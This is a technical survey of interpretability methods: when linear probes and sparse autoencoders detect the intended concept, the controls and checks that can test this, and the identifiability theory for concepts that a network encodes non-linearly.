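In typical experiments, *Probing the Probes* trained probes on a late layer of a ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 images with each object and 50 without. Because the layer has far more activations than there were training images, many different directions would have separated those images perfectly, and the fitting method picks one. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but the probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

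A probe that is accurate on new images has done more than memorise its training images, but it may be detecting something that accompanies the concept. The representation may also be so rich that a probe could read almost anything from it.

### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

We would expect a probe to use a correlated feature when doing so raises its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it can happen even when there is no accuracy to gain. Their lemma makes three assumptions:

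- Some coordinates of the representation depend on the concept, and the remaining coordinates depend on other things.
- The concept's own coordinates separate the labels perfectly.
- On the hardest examples, the ones closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept's coordinates, the other coordinates also separate the labels.

A maximum-margin probe then gives the other coordinates some weight. Four photographs show why, in an example where the probe should detect the type of bird, $z_1$, and ignore the scenery, $z_2$.

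| Photograph | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Distance from boundary, weights (1, 0) | Distance from boundary, weights (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinct waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Indistinct landbird on land | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear waterbird on land | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Clear landbird on water | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four photographs correctly. The one that uses only the bird has a margin of 1, set by the two indistinct birds. Tilting the boundary towards the scenery moves it away from those two and closer to the two clear birds, which started farther from it. The maximum-margin probe therefore weights bird and scenery equally. The proof of the lemma likewise shows that a small enough tilt always moves the boundary away from the hard examples without making any easy example the new closest one.

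Equal weights are also what misclassified the waterbird in a forest in the earlier example.

In the table, bird and scenery are uncorrelated, since each of the four combinations appears once. Balancing the groups in a probe's training data therefore does not guarantee that the probe uses only the intended concept, because a correlation among the hard examples can be enough to make it use a spurious feature. The lemma applies to the maximum-margin solution. A probe trained briefly or with a weight penalty may reach a different solution, but not necessarily a better one.

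Kumar and colleagues suggest comparing the probe with a cleaner one, trained on examples that all share one value of the other label. If we keep only the two photographs on water, they differ only in $z_1$, so the new probe points exactly along the bird axis. The comparison uses examples that break the usual correlation, such as waterbirds on land. If the original probe's accuracy on them is $\mathrm{Acc}$ and the cleaner probe's is $\mathrm{Acc}^*$, the spuriousness score is

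$$\psi=\left|\,1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}}{\mathrm{Acc}^*}\right|$$

With accuracies of 60% and 90%, the score is 0.33. A score of zero is reassuring only about the feature that the experimenter held fixed, because both probes may rely on some other feature that nobody labelled.

### Probes that never saw the concept

*Probing the Probes* builds deliberately misaligned probes to test how well they perform. It first fits a standard probe for horses, runs it on images without horses, and collects 50 that the probe wrongly flags. It then fits a second probe to separate those false positives from ordinary images without horses, so the second probe's training data contains no horses.

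Across the 148 objects, the misaligned probes detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probes. The misaligned and standard probe directions for each object had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

Part of this resemblance follows from the design. The false alarms are images that score highly on the standard probe, so a probe that learns to recognise them partly copies the standard one, including whatever it got right about horses. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object, and measured accuracy again:

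| Probe | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Standard, same weights at every image position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Difference between the two average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The outline-based probes had the lowest accuracy on the original images and the highest on random backgrounds, so anyone choosing a probe by ordinary accuracy would have picked the wrong one. But none of the probes did well. Pasted objects look unnatural and some fill only a small part of the image, so backgrounds may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

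Maps of where in the image each probe responded gave more direct evidence. Probes for "car" often responded to the road, and probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Training on more images improved the standard probes but not the ones based on average activations, because one counterexample in a hundred barely changes an average.

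### Random features also allow linear decoding

A probe can also succeed because the representation is rich, even if the network has learned nothing about the concept. Suppose the features are many waves $\cos(w_jz+b_j)$ of a number $z$, with random frequencies $w_j$ and offsets $b_j$. Each wave is nonlinear in $z$, but a weighted sum of enough of them can closely approximate $z$, so a linear probe can recover it. Given enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input.

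Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how many features a linear probe needs to recover hidden variables from an untrained network. They drew two hidden numbers, passed them through 256 random waves, and fed the result to a small network with random weights. At a width of about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. The probe did no better on a network they had trained to report the numbers.

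They propose three checks that look at the whole representation and not only at the probe's output.

- Reverse predictivity: predict the representation from the concepts, using linear regression, and compute the share of its variance that they explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h(x)-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h(x)-\mathbb E h\|^2}$$

- Spectral concentration: find the directions along which the representation varies most, keeping as many as there are independent concepts. Rescale them to equal variance and compute the average share of each that the concepts explain.
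- Transfer: fit a probe on inputs in one style, then test it on inputs in another style that vary in the same concepts.

With $r$ independent concepts, reverse predictivity cannot exceed the share of variance in the $r$ leading directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report it as a fraction of that share.

Suppose a representation has two unrelated coordinates, one for scenery with variance 4 and one for the bird with variance 1. A probe can identify the bird perfectly, but the bird explains only 1/5 of the variance, which is a quarter of the 4/5 that a single direction could explain at most. Spectral concentration is 0 because the leading direction encodes the scenery. If the two variances are swapped, the bird explains the maximum 4/5 and spectral concentration is 1.

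Low scores on reverse predictivity and spectral concentration show that the concept is not one of the main axes of the representation. They do not show that the probe is misaligned, since it has found the right direction in both cases. A last layer can still use a low-variance direction by giving it a large weight.

### Results for trained networks

In the simulation, reverse predictivity distinguished networks that a probe could not. At a width of 1,024, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the random network, 78% in a trained network, and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Reading a concept from a low-variance direction requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the concepts into the highest-variance directions. The simulation's test on out-of-distribution data distinguished the networks less clearly, because wide random networks did nearly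 as well as the trained ones.

For vision models, Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West. Each scene has four people and two animals, and their positions are the concepts. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, to the same architecture with random weights. The transfer rows use features averaged over the image, and the others use the model's single summary vector.

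| | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions that a probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Fraction of the ceiling, underwater style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

A better-tuned probe raised the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66, so the first row overstates what pretraining adds. The tenfold gap in reverse predictivity is clearer evidence that pretraining made the positions a larger part of the representation, though they still take up only about a third of what they could.

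Five other vision transformers also scored higher than the same models with random weights. On CelebA photographs, the two pretrained models tested reached 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% for random weights. Larger DINOv3 models had higher probe accuracy but lower reverse predictivity, so higher probe accuracy in a larger model does not mean that the concepts have become main axes.

Pretrained models do not always score higher than networks with random weights. On dSprites and MPI3D, two sets of simple generated images, probes worked better on the pretrained model, but its reverse predictivity was lower. The random networks' activations varied along only a few directions, which made high reverse predictivity easy to reach. Some of these comparisons also reversed when the researchers coded the concepts differently.

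Transfer is the most useful of the three checks for detecting a misnamed direction, because a cue specific to one style fails in another. Such failures are common. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) studied 46 vision models and ten changes of concept, such as two to three or clean to dirty. Each change appeared in several kinds of image, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres.

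They estimated the direction of each change within one kind of image and checked whether it also held in another. They detected a consistent direction in 99.1% of cases within one kind, but in only 52.2% across kinds. The rate across kinds was highest for dog to horse (99.3%), where the shapes stay similar from photographs to sketches, and lowest for dry to wet (18.3%). These figures count any statistically detectable agreement, even when it is weak. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, agreement was detectable for every pair of number images, but some of the cosines were as low as 0.08. A probe for "three" trained on handwritten digits may therefore mostly detect the shape of the numeral.

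### Separating a concept's own contribution from what it shares

Reverse predictivity can be misleading when concepts are correlated. In Waterbirds, where the correlation between bird label and background is 0.87, the bird label would explain 0.87² = 76% of the variance of a representation that contained only the background.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, divide the variance among all labelled concepts at once. The outcome that the network predicts counts as one of them. The method works on one layer at a time:

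1. Scale every concept and every activation to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that have the greatest covariance with each other. Subtract both and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. For each combination of activations, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the pair. Credit each concept with the extra variance that it explains.
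4. Add up the credits. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

Variance that two concepts share is attributed to the stronger one. If the representation contains only the background, the background enters first and explains all the variance, so the bird is assigned 0% instead of 76%.

In simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, of which only 15 affected the network, ICON came closest to the concepts' true shares of importance in the internal layers. Its error just before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON assigned to them barely changed.

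Rane and colleagues tested skin-cancer classifiers with an artificial shortcut, the outline of a microscope lens added to some melanoma images. They trained ten networks, each with a different share of marked images. As the share rose from 0% to 90%, the importance that ICON assigned to the lens rose from about 0% to 43%. They also examined a network trained without the lens, using test data in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. ICON's estimate of the lens's importance was below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's estimate rose to 12% because the probe was measuring a correlation in the test data.

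The concepts that the brain-scan networks had learned were unknown, so ICON's answers were checked by other means. A network that identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy turned out to represent mainly sex. Retraining it on data where sex and drinking were unrelated lowered accuracy to 53.3%, although the smaller training set may account for some of the drop. In a network that predicts age, a linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age itself. ICON scored both near zero, and a further test found no evidence that the prediction depended on either once age was accounted for.

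ICON's rule of favouring the stronger concept can also nearly hide a substantial shortcut when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. Suppose a Waterbirds network's score is 0.6 times the bird plus 0.4 times the background, with each coded as −1 or 1. On data with the training correlation of 0.87, the rule assigns 96% of the variance to the bird and 4% to the background. On data where the two are unrelated, the shares are 69% and 31%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no method can divide shared variance uniquely, and they chose this rule to reduce false alarms.

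The unexplained 22% of the age predictor's output could come from a missing concept or from one that the network encodes non-linearly.

### Sparse autoencoders on sentences with known concepts

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a long list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b'$$

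ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features. A person then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Real text has no complete list of true concepts to check those names against, so the researchers behind *From Isolation to Entanglement* generated their own. A grammar produced about 380,000 sentences with labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By repeating some sentences more often, they set the correlation between positive sentiment and science anywhere from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and applied linear probes and four kinds of sparse autoencoder to the activations:

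- ReLU autoencoders, as described above.
- Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the largest features for each input, here 128.
- SpADE, which activates features according to their distance from the input and can capture more irregular shapes.
- Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences.

To compute the mean correlation coefficient, they found the single feature that correlated most with each concept in the training data, measured its correlation with that concept in the test data, and averaged over concepts. A value of 1 means each concept has its own feature, up to order and scale.

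Disentanglement and completeness help explain a low value. Both start from a table of how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept. For one feature, let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be its contributions to the $K$ concepts, scaled to add up to 1. Its disentanglement is

$$D=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\log_K p_j$$

A feature that contributes to only one concept has $D=1$, and one that contributes equally to two of four concepts has $D=0.5$. Completeness applies the same formula to one concept's contributions from all features, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. A concept that depends on a single feature has completeness 1, and one that depends equally on 10 of 1,000 features has completeness 0.67.

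The methods responded differently as positive sentiment and science became more correlated:

| Method | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Highest of all up to a correlation of 0.9, but declines after 0.5 and drops sharply near the end |
| SpADE | Steady up to 0.5, then declines |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Steady all the way to 1, and best or nearly best of the autoencoders |
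| Top-K autoencoder | Among the better autoencoders, but weaker on positive sentiment |
| ReLU autoencoder | No better than the leading autoencoders |

When labels are available, a probe is therefore the better choice unless the concepts almost always occur together. The advantage of sparse shift autoencoders is harder to interpret because the researchers trained them on the last layer and the other autoencoders on a middle layer. In pilot runs, though, the other autoencoders tended to do worse on the last layer.

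Disentanglement was high for every autoencoder, since most features responded to one concept, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. When a probe could use only a limited number of features, it usually needed about ten before its performance levelled off. With ReLU autoencoders, performance had not levelled off at 50. Someone who monitors only one "science" feature will therefore miss part of the concept.

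### Changing one feature moves other concepts

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should affect one concept and leave the others alone. To test this, the researchers set the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest normal activation. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in unrelated concepts. These are the averages, with the correlation between positive sentiment and science in brackets:

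| Autoencoder | Pythia (0.1) | Pythia (0.9) | Gemma (0.1) | Gemma (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. The total covers seven to nine unrelated concept values, so a typical side effect is a little under half the size of the intended one. For the best entry, 0.84, a typical side effect is about 15% of the size of the intended one.

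The side effects arose because each feature changed several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Some of the side effects may be measurement artefacts, because an activation five times the normal maximum lies far outside the final probes' training data. Even so, *From Isolation to Entanglement* is good evidence that a feature can correlate cleanly with one concept and still affect others when it is manipulated.

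Removing a concept's probe direction from the representation can also mislead. Some researchers conclude that a classifier relied on the concept if its accuracy falls after the removal. Kumar and colleagues tried this on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. They removed directions over several rounds, with a new probe each time, and accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the probe's data. The probes had picked up features that the task needed, so removing their directions destroyed those features too.

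### A checklist in order

The tests below are in rough order of increasing effort. The order also matters because an intervention on a direction that mixes two concepts is hard to interpret.

1. **Test on decorrelated data.** List the features most likely to accompany the concept, especially ones that move the activations strongly, since probes favour those. Build a test set with equal numbers of every combination, by collecting examples, replacing backgrounds or generating text. Report accuracy for each combination, and compute the spuriousness score against a probe trained with the other feature held fixed. If many concepts have labels, run ICON on this set too.
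2. **Fit misaligned controls.** Train one probe on the false alarms of the original, and another on the activations of the same network with random weights. If either comes within a few points of the original probe, the original's accuracy says little about what the network has learned or what the probe detects.
3. **Test transfer.** Keep the probe's direction fixed and apply it to another style, source or topic. Re-centre the activations and refit the scale of the output first, because both can shift even when the direction is right. In the cartoon scenes, the probes' $R^2$ in the other style fell as low as −58.8 without rescaling, and was 0.16 and 0.31 with it.
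4. **Intervene.** Change the concept in the input, keep everything else the same, and check that the probe's score follows. Then change the likely companions and check that it does not. If the direction is meant for controlling the model, move the activations along it in small steps and measure every labelled concept, not only the intended one. Repeat with random directions of the same length to see how much change any push of that size would cause.

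## Identifying concepts that are encoded non-linearly

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders represent concepts as directions, but a network can also encode a concept along a curve, as GPT-2 does with the days of the week. To recover such a concept, we need a non-linear map from the representation to the concept. There are so many non-linear maps that we cannot identify the right one using unlabelled data from one source, even if the concepts are independent and the data is unlimited.

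### Two solutions for the same unlabelled data

Take the bird score $z_1$ and the scenery score $z_2$ from the earlier rotation example, again independent and standard normal. Instead of rotating every point by the same 45 degrees, rotate each point by 90 degrees per unit of distance from the centre:

| $(z_1,z_2)$ | Rotation | $(u_1,u_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 180° | (−2, 0) |
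| (0, 1) | 90° | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 180° | (0, −2) |

Each thin ring of points rotates as a whole, so the cloud keeps its density and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard normals. If a function $f$ maps $z$ to images, then undoing the twist and applying $f$ maps $u$ to the same images with the same frequencies. But both coordinates of $u$ change between the first two rows, which differ only in the bird. Neither a linear map nor stretching each coordinate separately can undo the twist.

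Non-normal concepts removed the ambiguity when the mixing was linear, but they don't when it is non-linear. We can stretch each concept until it follows a normal distribution, apply the twist, and reverse the stretches. The new coordinates are still independent and have the original distributions. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) make the general point that so many non-linear transformations preserve independence that independence can't identify anything useful.

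A second source of data can rule out the twist if we know that the concepts are independent within each source. Suppose $z_1$ has mean 1 in the second source and nothing else changes. The true coordinates remain independent there, but the twisted ones become dependent.

### Data filtered by concept

*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) showed how to recover a few chosen concepts without recovering every hidden factor. An input is $x=f(z)$, where $z$ lists the hidden factors and $f$ can be any differentiable function that maps different values of $z$ to different inputs. A concept is a weighted sum of the hidden factors, $t=a\cdot z$, so it is linear in $z$ but can be highly non-linear in the input $x$.

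The method needs one unfiltered data set and several filtered ones. To build a filtered set, someone chooses a target value $b$, estimates $t$ for each image with a normally distributed error of variance $\sigma^2$, and keeps the images whose estimate equals $b$. If $p(z)$ is the unfiltered distribution, the filtered one is

$$p_b(z)\ \propto\ p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

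A data set can also be filtered on several concepts at once. For $n$ concepts, $n+2$ data sets (the unfiltered one and $n+1$ sufficiently varied filtered ones) determine the concepts' values up to order, scale and shift. This number doesn't depend on how many hidden factors there are. Five concepts among 1,000 factors need seven data sets, while methods that recover every factor from interventions need about 1,000.

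A single concept, redness, shows how the argument works. Let $\sigma=1$ and filter once with $b=1$ and once with $b=3$. The log-ratios to the unfiltered distribution are

$$\log\frac{p_1}{p}=t-\frac{t^2}{2}+c_1,\qquad \log\frac{p_3}{p}=3t-\frac{t^2}{2}+c_3$$

We can estimate both ratios by training classifiers to tell each filtered set from the unfiltered one. The function $f$ does not affect the ratios because it is the same in all three sets. Subtracting the first ratio from the second leaves $2t$ plus a constant, which is the redness of each image up to scale and shift. The first filtered set alone would give only $(t-1)^2$, which is the same for redness values of 0 and 2.

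With several concepts, each log-ratio is a sum of such quadratics. The proof takes two models that fit the data, sets their log-ratios equal, differentiates, and solves the resulting linear equations. This requires the target values to differ, since two sets with $b=3$ would give a difference of zero. It also requires that, for any two concepts, some set filters on the first without the second, and another on the second without the first. If every filter for red objects also selects large ones, we cannot use the data to separate red from large.

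Four sets would be enough for bird and scenery: one unfiltered, one filtered on the bird, one on the scenery, and one on both with different target values. The unfiltered distribution cancels from the ratios, so the strong correlation in Waterbirds does not affect them. This is an advantage over the log-posteriors discussed earlier, which include that correlation. The filter is the weak point, because if the water influences how people sort blurry photographs by bird type, the recovered concept will include the water.

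Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two to four concepts, three to eight hidden factors and $n+1$ filtered sets. The learned values explained 94–99% of the variance in the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 and was 0.87 with four concepts. These problems are far smaller than the 1,000-factor case that makes the theorem attractive.

Rajendran and colleagues also tested two versions of CLIP on 3d-Shapes, a set of generated images with known properties. Logistic regression found a direction for each property, and on new images the values along the shape direction clustered around a separate level for each shape. The values from the two models were roughly linearly related, as the theorem predicts. They caution that CLIP's training objective does not match their assumptions, so the theorem does not explain this result. The experiment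 is essentially a linear probe trained on labels, and probes can succeed for the other reasons given earlier.

The language-model experiment is even further from the theorem. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, another version of the same work, tried to make LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, more truthful. An existing method adds a fixed vector to the activations, the average difference between the representations of true and false answers. The new method gives more weight to differences from examples that resemble the current text. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was as follows:

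| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Weighted differences | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The new method scored 0.7 points higher than the old one and changed the model's other behaviour more. The experiment assumes that truthfulness is already a direction in the activations, so it does not test whether filtered data can identify a concept.

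### Differences between classes

Filtering requires someone to judge each concept. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses ordinary class labels instead. It assumes that each class affects only some of the concepts, that the concepts are independent within a class, and that a smooth, invertible function turns the concepts into the input. It places no other restrictions on the form of that function or the distributions of the concepts.

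The basic result compares two classes. Suppose sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". If a model fits the data with no more links between classes and concepts than the true model has, its coordinate for "shell" cannot depend on any of the shark's concepts. Its coordinates for "predator" and "sleek body" cannot depend on "ocean" or "shell", but may mix those two concepts with each other. This comparison guarantees nothing about the coordinate for "ocean", which both classes share.

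To separate every class-related concept, the classes must meet a condition called structural diversity. For each concept there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has it, while the rest of the group together cover all the other concepts. Zheng and colleagues give this example, where 1 means that the class affects the concept:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
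| $z_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing class 1 with class 3 isolates $z_1$, because class 3 lacks $z_1$ but has the other two concepts. Comparing class 3 with class 1 isolates $z_2$, and comparing class 1 with class 4 isolates $z_3$. Three classes are therefore enough here, whereas a standard older approach needs $2n+1$, or seven. The guarantee is weaker than the one for filtered data, since each coordinate may be any invertible distortion of its concept.

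When some concepts violate structural diversity, the pairwise guarantees still hold for the others. This matters because real classes often overlap. If all dog breeds are furry and bark, comparing breeds cannot separate "furry" from "barks". Waterbirds has the same problem because bird and scenery both change with the single label, so their rows in the table would be identical. Concepts that no class affects, such as lighting, can be separated from the rest as a group under a mild extra condition, but separating them from one another requires further assumptions.

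In simulations, models recovered the concepts better when their training data met the conditions. The evidence from real images is harder to assess. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Zheng and colleagues varied one learned coordinate at a time and saw changes that they named "sleeve length" or "heel height". They showed the coordinates with the largest variation and did not compare them with measured sleeve lengths, so these names carry the same risk as the names of sparse autoencoder features. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained mixed.

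### Matching learned factors to named concepts

Even a method that separates the factors perfectly doesn't identify which concept each one represents. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) assume that an earlier method has already separated the factors, up to their order and a distortion of each one. They then need only a small labelled set to learn which factor corresponds to which concept and how to convert its scale.

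For each concept, the linear estimator runs one regression on all the learned factors:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\ \frac1n\,\|C-\Phi\beta\|^2+\lambda\sqrt p\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\|\beta^{j}\|$$

$C$ holds the $n$ labels for the concept, and $\Phi$ holds $p$ features of each of the $d$ factors, such as the factor and its square. $\beta^j$ holds the weights on the features of factor $j$. The penalty, known as the group lasso, tends to set all the weights for an irrelevant factor to zero. The method then assigns each concept a different factor, choosing the assignment with the largest total weight.

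The theorem gives a number of labels that is enough to guarantee the right match. One example has ten concepts, one feature per factor, a true weight of 1 on standardised factors, and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If no two factors have a correlation above 0.036, about 2,500 labelled examples guarantee that all ten matches are correct with 95% probability. Twenty concepts would need only about 12% more, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Fokkema and colleagues report that the method works well with few labels in practice, so the theorem probably overestimates how many are needed.

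The condition on correlations is a bigger limitation. The theorem never allows a correlation above 1/14, or about 0.07, between two factors. Fokkema and colleagues introduce the problem with a model that learns from Swiss photographs to associate cows with mountains, but the guarantee doesn't cover a correlation that strong. In a labelled sample of Waterbirds, the label "waterbird" would fit the scenery factor nearly as well as the bird factor. Labelling extra examples of the rare combinations reduces the correlation, and probably helps more than labelling the same number of common ones.

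A second estimator replaces the chosen features with kernels, which measure how similar two examples are on each factor. It can handle any invertible distortion, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. Both estimators could supply the concepts for a concept bottleneck model.

### A common framework, with noise and sparsity

Xi and Bloem-Reddy's rule about the remaining ambiguities describes the structure these results share. Squires and Ravikumar extend the rule to generators that add noise, where a further ambiguity appears. Suppose a sensor reads "high" half the time and "low" half the time. One explanation is that two equally common concepts each produce their own reading. Another is that concept A occurs 75% of the time and produces "high" in two thirds of those cases, while concept B occurs the other 25% of the time and always produces "low". Both explanations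 give the same data, but under the second, a "low" reading is equally likely to come from A or B.

The extended rule therefore requires all the candidate generators to share one noise process that never makes two different noise-free distributions identical. Adding normal noise with a known covariance meets this condition. To prove a new identifiability result, one then has to find the transformations that both the concept distributions and the generators permit.

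Squires and Ravikumar apply the rule to an idealised sparse autoencoder. The representation is a linear combination of concept directions, with more concepts than dimensions and at most $s$ concepts active at once. No linear map can recover that many concepts, so decoding must be non-linear even though the encoding is linear. The concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if any $2s$ of the directions are linearly independent and every combination of $s$ concepts can occur.

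For example, suppose three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane. If only one is active at a time, the data lie on three lines, and each line gives the direction of one concept. If two can be active at once, the point (1, 1) could come from the third concept or from the first two together. In $p$ dimensions, the condition allows at most $p/2$ active concepts. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition on directions, which may help explain why training one twice on the same data can produce very different features.

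### Predicting attribute values that the data do not contain

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend the framework to data from several conditions and ask what follows for conditions nobody has observed. An attribute $a$, such as the weather or a drug dose, changes the distribution of the concepts $c$, and the concepts generate the input in the same way for every attribute. The main quantity is the attribute potential, which compares one attribute with a reference $a_0$:

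$$\Delta_a(c)=\log p(c\mid a)-\log p(c\mid a_0)$$

The log-ratios in the redness example have this form, with the unfiltered images as the reference. In the two-source example, where the mean of $z_1$ rose from 0 to 1, the potential is $z_1-\tfrac12$.

Two models that agree on all the observed attributes can differ only by a transformation $\tau$ of the concepts, with potentials related by $\Delta'_a(c)=\Delta_a(\tau(c))$. If we know that the potentials are linear in the concepts, the potential $z_1-\tfrac12$ determines $z_1$ up to scale and shift but leaves $z_2$ undetermined. A third source that shifts $z_2$ would determine the rest up to a linear map and a shift. In general, the data identify the part of the concept space in which the attributes shift the concepts.

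The two models also agree on an unseen attribute exactly when the same equation holds for it. The equation is guaranteed to hold for an unseen attribute only if something links that attribute to the observed ones, because a flexible model can match every observed attribute and still produce arbitrary outputs for a new one.

Suppose the data contain clear days, rainy days and clear nights, but no rainy nights. If rain shifts the mean of the concepts by (1, 0), night shifts it by (0, 2), and the potentials add up, rain and night together must shift it by (1, 2). The three observed conditions then determine the distribution of images on rainy nights. But if wet roads reflect headlights only at night, the potentials do not add up, and this cannot be detected from the observed data. A model can allow for such interactions, but it then needs data from more conditions. With ten on-off attributes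 and interactions only between pairs, 56 observed conditions (no attributes, each alone and every pair) determine all 1,024.

The theory also requires every concept value to be possible under every attribute. Waterbirds meets this requirement only because 5% of the birds are on the wrong background. If a condition contained no waterbirds on land, or an experimenter fixed a concept at one exact value, the potentials would be infinite or undefined. Yi and colleagues recover several older theorems by combining their framework with arguments specific to each model, but they report no experiments.

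### The non-linear representation dilemma

Restrictions on the map also matter when researchers interpret a trained network. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers can look for a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They use the map to replace one variable's value with its value from another input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights passed such a test with 100% accuracy on a task they could not perform.

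A flexible map can find structure that the network did not learn. Suppose a network has one random activation, which is 0.2 for a waterbird on water, 0.5 for a landbird on land, 0.9 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on water. No single threshold separates the two kinds of bird, but a map that works like a lookup table identifies both the bird and the scenery perfectly, because each of the four images has a different activation. It could identify the colour of one pixel in the same way. The table has no entry for 0.7, so it cannot classify a new image with that activation.

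Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but misses concepts such as the day of the week, which a network can encode as a circle. A reasonable compromise is to choose a limited family of non-linear maps before looking at the results, for instance one smooth curve per coordinate, and to justify it by an assumption about how the network encodes the concept. The map then has to work on new inputs, including combinations of concepts that were absent when it was fitted.

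Testing a non-linear map on new inputs is not enough to show that a network encodes a concept, because a powerful map can compute the concept from activations that merely preserve the image. Non-linear maps therefore need the same random-weights control as linear probes.

The theorems in this section restrict the map through assumptions about the data, and each assumption suggests a check:

| Extra information | Main assumption | Guarantee | How to check the assumption |
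|---|---|---|---|
| None | Independent concepts, any non-linear mixing | No separation of the concepts | No check helps; more information is necessary |
| Sparsity | At most $s$ active concepts, linear mixing, any $2s$ directions independent | Each concept up to order and scale | Count the active features, look for nearly parallel directions, and compare features across training runs |
| Filtered data | Each filter responds only to its own concepts, with normal errors | Chosen concepts up to order, scale and shift | List the concepts and target values behind each set; change the background in some images and see whether the sorters' judgments change |
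| Class labels | Concepts independent within each class, structural diversity | Each class-related concept up to order and distortion; fewer if diversity is partial | Draw up the table of classes and concepts and look for identical rows; test for correlations within each class |
| Concept labels | Factors already separated and almost uncorrelated | The correct match between factors and names | Compute the correlations between factors; test the match on rare combinations |
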